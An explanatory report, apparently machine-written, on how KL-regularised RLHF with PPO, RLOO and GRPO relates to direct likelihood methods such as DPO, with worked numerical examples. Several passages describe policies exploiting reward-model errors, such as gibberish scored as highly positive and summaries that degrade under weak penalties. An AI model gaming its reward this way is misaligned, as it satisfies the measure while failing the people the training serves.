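# How KL-regularised reward maximisation relates to direct log-likelihood objectives in RLHF

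## Background on preference data, reward models and the KL-regularised objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those comparisons and gives any response a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The method draws on economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as machine learning (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

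The reinforcement learning step usually aims to raise the score while keeping the language model close to a fixed copy of the model it started from. Newer methods skip reinforcement learning and fit the language model directly to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The two approaches are closely related, and a few definitions are enough to show how.

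### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To write a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

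log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09, and its log-probability is the sum −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. (Logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat.) Long responses have very low log-probabilities even when no single token is surprising, because each token adds a negative term.

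In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats a language model as a policy π(y|x), with the prompt as the situation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) treats the whole response as one action, which receives one reward and ends the episode. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) instead treats each token as an action. Each action then only adds a token to the text, so the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next situation. Both descriptions give a response the same log-probability.

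Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of responses that people have written to a set of prompts. This already maximises likelihood, but on human-written text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, explain why this objective can fail to produce high-quality text. It does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

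A frozen copy of the SFT model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, the fixed model to which later training should stay close. For any one response, the log-ratio

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

measures how much more likely the trained model makes that response than the reference does. If training doubles the probability of the three-token response from 0.09 to 0.18, its log-ratio is log 2, or 0.69.

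### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Labellers compare responses because they find it hard to score them consistently. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as they got used to the model's changing output, so the team switched to asking for the best of four responses. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

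The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the probability that one beats the other. The zero point is arbitrary because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. Ouyang and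 colleagues shift their rewards so that the human demonstrations have an average reward of zero.

To build a reward model, researchers usually take the SFT model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in a layer that produces one number. They then fit it to the pairs by maximum likelihood, which means minimising

loss(r) = − average over pairs of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

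A pair contributes 0.69 to this loss when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. This is logistic regression with a neural network computing the scores. Disagreement among labellers sets the scale of the rewards. If labellers always prefer y_w, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, so no finite gap minimises it.

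Labellers often disagree. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, two labellers made the same choice about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, this would mean each labeller picks the more popular response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 1.7. The study's reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers. Under the same assumption, a perfect predictor would be about 84% accurate, so disagreement among labellers explains only part of the reward models' errors.

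A single reward may not capture people's preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce their choices. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such cycles among the ways real preferences depart from the model, along with drift during labelling, dependence on framing, and multiple dimensions that the model reduces to one number. Swamy and colleagues call the single-reward assumption unreasonable for data pooled across many raters, though they adopt it for most of their analysis. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, to account for the mistakes people make even when one option is far better. Most of the theory connecting RLHF to direct methods assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so these weaknesses affect both approaches.

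### KL divergence in its two directions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) [ log p(y) − log q(y) ]

which is the average log-ratio over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, because the average runs over draws from p only. When π is the model in training, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the reverse KL and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the forward KL. An example with only two possible responses, A and B, shows how much the direction can matter.

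| Reference: chance of A, B | Policy: chance of A, B | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 90%, 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 50%, 50% | 99.9%, 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 99.9%, 0.1% | 50%, 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, the policy almost never produces B, a response that the reference gives half the time. The reverse KL is low and would never exceed log 2 (0.69) however rare B became, while the forward KL would grow without limit. In the last row, the policy often produces a response that the reference almost never gives, and the reverse KL is the larger of the two. Reverse KL therefore penalises a policy heavily for producing responses the reference would not give, but fairly lightly for dropping some of the responses it would.

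Maximising the average log-probability of a dataset minimises the forward KL divergence, from the data distribution to the model, because the other term in that divergence, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. Swamy and colleagues use this to describe RLHF as two projections: fitting the reward model minimises a forward KL from the preference data, and the reinforcement learning that follows minimises a reverse KL.

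### The objective and the reasons for the penalty

The KL-regularised objective, which RLHF maximises over policies π, is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The expectation is over prompts from a dataset and responses drawn from π. The coefficient β is the amount of reward the policy must gain to offset one more nat of divergence. Since the reverse KL is an average log-ratio, one can also apply the penalty to each response by subtracting β times its log-ratio from its reward. With β = 0.1, a response with reward 3 and a log-ratio of 10 has a penalised reward of 2.

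Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at 10 nats over a continuation of about 24 tokens. That is 0.42 nats per token, so the trained model made its typical token about one and a half times as likely as the reference model did. Multiplied over all the tokens, this made a typical continuation about 22,000 times as likely.

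Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained, and it keeps the policy varied by discouraging collapse onto a single answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) repeat both reasons in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced the best-known direct method (DPO). Collapsing onto one whole response produces a much larger KL divergence than dropping half the reference's range did in the two-response example, where the divergence was at most 0.69 nats. If a policy always gives the same response, its KL divergence from the reference is minus the reference log-probability of that response, which is 2.41 nats for the three-token example and far more for a paragraph.

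There is direct evidence for the first reason. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with penalties of different strengths and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation people's ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that used a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy produced strings of repeated words that the classifier rated 99.97% positive. The output was still gibberish when they added a bonus for randomness, so at least with that reward, variety alone was not enough and the policy also needed to stay close to natural text.

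The KL penalty helps keep the model's text fluent, but it does not ensure good behaviour. During the same project, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so that training still kept the model close to natural language but optimised it for the lowest ratings. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only readable, sexually explicit text.

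### From 2017 to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with no language model or reference policy. They used the Bradley–Terry model to fit rewards to people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and added the KL penalty, following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. For the two storytelling styles they tried, 5,000 human comparisons were enough. Summarisation took 60,000, and the resulting models mostly copied sentences from the source.

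Ziegler and colleagues also tested when to collect the comparisons. In their online runs, people kept labelling new responses from the current policy, and the team kept retraining the reward model. In their offline runs, all the labels came from responses of the original model. Online collection made no difference for style, but on the two summarisation datasets labellers preferred the online results to the offline ones 64% and 65% of the time. The policy's training can also be online, with new responses sampled from the current policy, or offline, with a fixed set of responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the offline case as one where an analyst receives a fixed log and cannot change how it was produced. In standard RLHF, the human labels may be fixed, but the reinforcement learning step keeps sampling new responses, and the reward model scores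 each one.

Stiennon and colleagues moved to collecting labels in large batches and used the SFT model as the reference. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions, and their InstructGPT models set the pattern of three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on human demonstrations, with about 13,000 training prompts.
2. Training a reward model on human rankings, with 33,000 prompts.
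3. Maximising the KL-regularised objective on 31,000 prompts without human labels, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, added a term to the objective for its main models that raises the log-probability of pretraining text, because PPO alone had made the models worse at some standard language tasks. So even this well-known example of RLHF optimised a plain likelihood term alongside the reward.

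Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to an SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. InstructGPT's training added both preference rankings and reinforcement learning with PPO, so the result shows that the two together improved on demonstrations alone. It doesn't test whether PPO was the right way to use the rankings.

In the comparisons that Swamy and colleagues cite from universities, companies and open-source projects, two-stage online training, which fits a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning, usually beats purely offline methods. They present this as a puzzle because all the human information about preferences is in the pairs. Passing it through a reward model can lose some of it but cannot add any, and the responses that the policy samples afterwards carry no new human judgements. By that reasoning, fitting the policy directly to the pairs by maximum likelihood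 should do at least as well, with much less machinery.

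## How PPO maximises reward minus the log-ratio penalty

Most of the machinery that a direct method would remove belongs to PPO. What PPO maximises is nevertheless simple: the average of each response's penalised reward, also called its KL-adjusted reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

Over responses drawn from π, the average log-ratio is KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the average of the penalised reward R is the KL-regularised objective. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) start from this equivalence and ask how much of PPO is necessary for this problem.

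Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. A policy that gives A 90% of the time has log-ratios of 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. The KL-adjusted rewards are then 0.71 for A and 0.80 for B, and their average under this policy is 0.72. Because B has the higher KL-adjusted reward, the policy would improve by producing B slightly more often. The best split is 88% A and 12% B, where the two KL-adjusted rewards are equal.

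A real language model has far too many possible responses to list, so training has to estimate the gradient from samples. The gradient of the objective is

∇E[R] = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The log-ratio inside R also depends on the parameters, but this adds only −β times the average of ∇ log π(y|x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses the formula directly. It samples a response from the policy, treats R as a fixed number, and changes the parameters to raise the response's log-probability in proportion to R, or lower it if R is negative. Supervised fine-tuning makes the same kind of update, but with human-written responses that all have the same positive weight in place of R.

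These weights can be very noisy. If every response to a prompt has a KL-adjusted reward between 10 and 11, REINFORCE raises the log-probability of whatever it samples, and the differences in quality emerge only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt, reduces this noise. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Advantage Matching* that, for the optimal policy, the exact value to subtract is β times the logarithm of the partition function, the sum that makes that policy's probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum over all possible responses, so algorithms have to estimate a baseline, and PPO trains a second network to do it.

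### One step of PPO

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With their settings, one step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a summary for each of 512 prompts, with at most 53 tokens per summary.
2. The reward model gives each summary one score, which it reads off at the token that marks the end of the text. A summary without that token gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model has only learned to score complete texts.
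3. For every token, the program computes the log-ratio to the reference policy and records −β times that number as the token's reward, with β = 0.05. It adds the reward model's score to the last token.
4. A value network predicts, at each position, the sum of the rewards still to come. The program compares these predictions with the actual rewards to give each token an advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected.
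5. The program adjusts the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, within limits. It also adjusts the value network to make its predictions more accurate.

The token rewards in the third step add up to R(x, y), so splitting the penalty over the tokens doesn't change the objective.

The usual method for the fourth step is generalised advantage estimation. It first computes a one-step surprise for each token: the token's reward, plus the value predicted after it, minus the value predicted before it. The advantage is the token's own surprise plus those of all later tokens, with a weight of λ for the next one, λ² for the one after that, and so on. Here is a made-up response of three tokens with a score of 2:

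| Token | Reward | Value predicted before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The whole response earns 1.95, but the value network predicted 1.0. With λ = 1, the first token's advantage is the difference, 0.95. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, because it depends on the random sampling of every later token. With λ = 0, the advantage is only the rise in the prediction from 1.0 to 1.2. That is less noisy, but any error in the value network carries over into the policy's training. Huang and colleagues use λ = 0.95.

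For the fifth step, PPO compares the policy with π_old, a frozen copy of the policy as it was when it wrote the batch. For each token it computes the probability ratio

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and maximises the average of

min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

where Aₜ is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and make four passes over each batch. In the first pass π and π_old are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the update is the REINFORCE update with a separate weight for each token. In later passes the samples are slightly out of date, and the ratio corrects for this.

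Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% more likely, raising its probability further no longer increases the objective, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token with a negative advantage likewise stops contributing once it has become more than 20% less likely. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the objective keeps its gradient so that later passes can correct it.

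### The penalty ratio and the clipping ratio

PPO divides the policy's probabilities by those of two different models, and both ratios appear to serve the same purpose of limiting how far the policy changes.

| | Ratio to the reference policy | Ratio to the previous policy |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | π_ref, usually fixed for the whole run | π_old, replaced at every new batch |
| Where it enters | the reward, as −β times its logarithm | the policy update, as a factor on the advantage |
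| What it limits | total distance from the starting model | the change made with one batch |
| Setting | β | ε |
| Effect on the best policy | changes it | leaves it as it was |

Suppose the reference policy gives a token a 10% probability, and the policy gave it 30% when it generated the batch. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the token's penalty is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. If the update then raises the token's probability to 33%, its clipping ratio is 33/30 = 1.1, which is within the allowed range.

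Clipping can't replace the penalty, because its limit resets with every batch. A token whose probability rises by 20% per batch is 6.2 times as likely after ten batches, and the run by Huang and colleagues has about 1,950 batches. Clipping is still needed alongside the penalty, which determines the policy that training should reach but doesn't prevent a single noisy batch from changing the policy too much.

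### What each part is for, and what it needs

The reward model gives one score for a whole response, which doesn't show which tokens deserve the credit. The value network addresses this problem, but of PPO's additions it needs the most compute and memory. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO typically keeps up to four models in memory: the policy and value network, which it trains, and the reference policy and reward model, which it doesn't. Practitioners also have to choose the value network's starting point, the weight of its loss, and whether to clip its updates. Huang and colleagues start it from the reward model so that its early predictions are not random. After training, it works much like a reward model that scores every token.

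The size of each PPO update scales with the size of the advantages, which depends on the reward model's units and changes during training. PPO implementations therefore normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The main choice is which tokens to average over.

Reward normalisation can mean shifting the reward model's scores or rescaling them. Shifting them so that human demonstrations average zero doesn't change the best policy, but rescaling them can. Dividing the scores by 2 while leaving β unchanged gives the same best policy as keeping the original scores and doubling β. Dividing the whole KL-adjusted reward avoids this, because the reward and penalty shrink by the same factor. Huang and colleagues tested a version that divides the token rewards by their standard deviation but keeps their mean. (Subtracting a constant from every token's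 reward would penalise or favour long responses.) The resulting summaries were shorter and won fewer comparisons, but among summaries of similar length, the versions with and without normalisation did about equally well.

Ziegler and colleagues used an adaptive β to hold the KL divergence at 10 nats. This helps when nobody knows in advance how far a given β will let the policy move. Instead of choosing β, the experimenter chooses a target for the divergence and how fast β should respond. The objective therefore changes during the run, since β determines how much reward is needed to offset one nat of divergence.

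With a fixed β, the KL divergence from the reference policy can vary a lot between runs. In two runs of their 1-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues saw it reach about 50 and 85 nats, although β was 0.05 as usual. PPO had optimised its objective well, since these runs had higher KL-adjusted rewards than the others. But GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some consisted of words run together without spaces. The poor summaries resulted from errors in the reward model and a penalty too weak to offset them.

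Large batches reduce gradient noise by averaging over more responses, but each update then needs more sampling and memory. On hard tasks, the best policy may be far from the supervised model, and a penalty for moving away from that model holds the policy back. A moving reference reduces this problem. After each update, the program moves the reference policy's parameters towards the current policy's by a small, chosen step size. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes rather than its total distance from the starting model, so the trained policy is not a solution to the KL-regularised objective with the original π_ref.

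PPO therefore has many settings to choose. Huang and colleagues list fourteen for the PPO stage and five for DPO.

### What happens without them

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, added three of these parts one after another to a basic PPO implementation. It already had a value network, generalised advantage estimation and clipping, and used batches of 64. They trained CodeLlama-34B, a 2023 programming model, on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The reward was 10 for a program that passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of problems the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

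| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO cut the model's success rate on introductory problems by more than half. Adding advantage normalisation brought it back to about where it started, and the gains beyond that came with large batches and a moving reference. Because the team added the parts in one fixed order, the table doesn't show what either of the last two would do alone.

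The same additions made hardly any difference in dialogue. Xu and colleagues scored a 7-billion-parameter model's responses with a reward model not used in training. The supervised model scored 0.532, basic PPO 0.706 and the full version 0.718. One plausible reason the additions matter much more on some other tasks is that an all-or-nothing reward on hard problems makes the gradient noisier than a reward model's graded scores do.

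Ahmadian and colleagues instead removed parts of PPO. They argue that its safeguards come from fields such as robot control, where a policy starts random and one bad update can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model starts competent and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and dialogue data, the reward after training fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 towards 0. This suggests that the value network's errors did more harm than the noise it removed would have done. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off, if anything, slightly improved the results.

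*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) argues for treating the whole response as a single action, because the reward model scores only complete responses and adding a token has a known result, which leaves no uncertain transitions for a value network to predict. The paper therefore considers REINFORCE with a simple baseline to be enough.

### Replacing the value network with more samples

The leave-one-out method, RLOO, samples k responses to the same prompt and uses the average KL-adjusted reward of the others as each response's baseline. If three responses have KL-adjusted rewards of 1, 2 and 6, their baselines are 4, 3.5 and 1.5, and their advantages are −3, −1.5 and 4.5. Because a response never contributes to its own baseline, the gradient remains correct on average. The method adds only one setting, k, but requires extra sampling.

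Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation and dialogue, and used GPT-4 to judge the outputs against reference responses from the datasets. The method listed as "PPO without clipping" uses λ = 1 and still has a learned baseline for each token.

| | Win rate, summaries (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Llama) | Average length, dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
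| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 tokens |
| PPO without clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 tokens |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 tokens |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 tokens |

The simpler methods win in every column, but the dialogue results for Llama need some caution. The methods rank in the same order by win rate and by response length, and PPO's responses averaged under 17 tokens, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. Huang and colleagues found that their judge's preference for PPO summaries grew with the summaries' length, so part of the gap may reflect length alone. But the simpler methods also got higher reward-model scores on test prompts, and all four methods were designed to maximise that reward. The two ablations are compatible. Xu and colleagues showed that PPO can work well with careful tuning,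 and language models can often be trained on tasks like these without PPO's more elaborate parts.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses to the same prompt, but it keeps PPO's clipping. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. For rewards of 1, 2 and 6, the advantages are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. These are the RLOO advantages multiplied by a constant, so the relative size of the updates within one group is the same for both methods.

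For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, s. Rewards of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a prompt with almost no difference in quality has as much influence as one with large differences. GRPO adds the KL penalty separately, with a fixed β, after rescaling the rewards, so dividing the rewards by s has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as multiplying β by s. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to reward, on prompts where the rewards are almost tied.

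### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO and RLOO subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, which the training software differentiates. The two approaches produce different gradients, even though both use an estimate of the same KL divergence.

The policy's parameters affect the KL divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and which responses the policy produces. When the software differentiates a loss, it holds the sampled responses fixed, so it misses the second effect. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences for the common estimators and find this mistake in several open-source projects.

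The simplest KL estimator, K1, is the log-ratio itself. If K1 is in the reward, it multiplies ∇ log π(y|x), which gives the correct gradient on average. If K1 is in the loss, differentiating it gives ∇ log π(y|x) alone, which averages to zero. The penalty then has no systematic effect at any β and only adds noise.

K3, which John Schulman proposed in a blog post, is an alternative with less noise when the policy is close to the reference. For each token it uses the inverse ratio u = π_ref/π and computes

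K3 = u − 1 − log u

K3 has the same average as K1 because u averages 1 over tokens drawn from π. K3 is also never negative. In the earlier example, where the policy gives A 90% of the time and the reference gives it 50%, K1 is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, while K3 is 0.14 for A and 2.39 for B. Both average 0.37, the true KL divergence.

The individual values show why using K3 in the reward is dangerous. The policy produces B less often than the reference does. K1 gives B a bonus, which raises its probability, whereas K3 gives B a large penalty, which lowers its probability further. The K3 penalty also grows as B becomes rarer. An estimator can therefore equal the divergence on average and still move the policy in the wrong direction.

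K3 works better in the loss, but for a single choice its average gradient there is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π) rather than the intended KL(π ‖ π_ref). This report calls KL(π_ref ‖ π) the forward KL (Tang and Munos call it the reverse). It still pulls the policy towards the reference, but it changes the best trade-off between reward and penalty. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the best policy gives A 81% of the time instead of 88%. GRPO commonly uses K3 in the loss, so it does not optimise the KL-regularised objective, and results about that objective's optimal policy don't apply to it exactly.

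Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a leave-one-out baseline and five responses per prompt, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. A program checked each final answer, so there was no learned reward model.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
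|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | correct gradient minus a forward-KL gradient for each token | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | forward-KL gradient for each token | stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, while Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1. Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms than with the other combination on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two combinations from the models' entropy or divergence.

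Tang and Munos found a smaller effect when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on similar problems with a β of 0.001. Training with K3 in the loss reached about the same training reward as training with the correct gradient, at the same KL divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of the divergence hardly differed. However, they measured reward during training, whereas Shah and colleagues saw their largest gain on subjects outside the training data, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

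The choice mattered much more when the policy began far from its target. In another test, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one purely by minimising the KL divergence. With K3 in the loss, training made little progress, while the correct gradient for each token steadily reduced the divergence. The divergence fell faster still when they also counted each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. A loss that treats tokens separately ignores this effect, but PPO includes it when the penalty is in the reward, because a token's advantage depends on the penalties that come after it.

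Even a correct penalty does not always help. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, lower values of β gave better results, and on a code-reasoning task the model did best with no penalty at all. A program checked the answers on that task, so there was no reward model to exploit, and preventing such exploitation is one of the main reasons for using a penalty. But when they trained on responses from policies several updates old, a common way to speed up large runs, training was unstable without a penalty. Either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it.

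## The optimal policy and the link between reward and log-ratio

The best policy under the KL-regularised objective has an exact formula. Ziegler and colleagues stated it in 2019 without deriving it, but the derivation takes only a few lines. For one prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The reward r is the same as β log exp(r/β), so it can go inside the logarithm next to the reference probability:

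J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets added up to one. They add up to the partition function instead:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β )

Dividing each term by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The square bracket therefore equals Z(x) π*(y|x), and moving Z(x) out of the logarithm gives

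J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) )

The policy has no influence on the first term. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser and β log Z(x) is the highest value the objective can reach. This proof comes from Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They conclude that maximising reward under a KL penalty is a form of distribution matching: the reward, β and the reference policy together define a target distribution, and training moves the policy towards it. (The penalty measures the distance from π_ref, while the divergence in the last formula measures the distance from π*.)

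For the derivation, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability, as language models normally do, and that rewards have an upper limit, so that Z(x) is finite. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the policy can freely set the probability of each response to each prompt. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it may be unable to represent π* exactly. The formula for J(π) still holds for every policy the network can represent, so the best of these is the one with the lowest KL(π ‖ π*).

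### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| exp(r/β) | 1 | 2.718 | 7.389 | |
| Reference probability × exp(r/β) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 | Z = 2.793 |
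| Optimal probability | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1 |
| Log-ratio at the optimum | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 | |
| KL-adjusted reward at the optimum | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.027 | |

Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the penalty is zero and the objective is the average reward, 0.7. At the optimum, the objective is log 2.793, or 1.027. The next table compares four policies.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from the reference | Objective | KL to π* |
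|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Each response a third of the time | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| π* | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Always C | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to 1.03, as the formula requires when β is 1. Always giving the best response earns the highest reward but scores lower on the objective than not training at all.

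### Reward as a log-ratio plus a constant

All three responses have the same KL-adjusted reward at the optimum, and this holds for any number of responses. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is therefore β times its log-ratio plus β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the log-ratio term from the reward gives the KL-adjusted reward, which must therefore be the same for every response to a given prompt.

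*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result with calculus. It differentiates the objective with respect to each response's probability, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the sum of the probabilities at one. Apart from terms that are the same for every response, the derivative is the KL-adjusted reward. If C had a higher KL-adjusted reward than A, moving a little probability from A to C would improve the objective. This would also raise C's log-ratio and lower A's, narrowing the gap between their KL-adjusted rewards. Once the KL-adjusted rewards of all responses are equal, no further improvement is possible. Conversely, a policy with the same KL-adjusted reward for every response must be π*.

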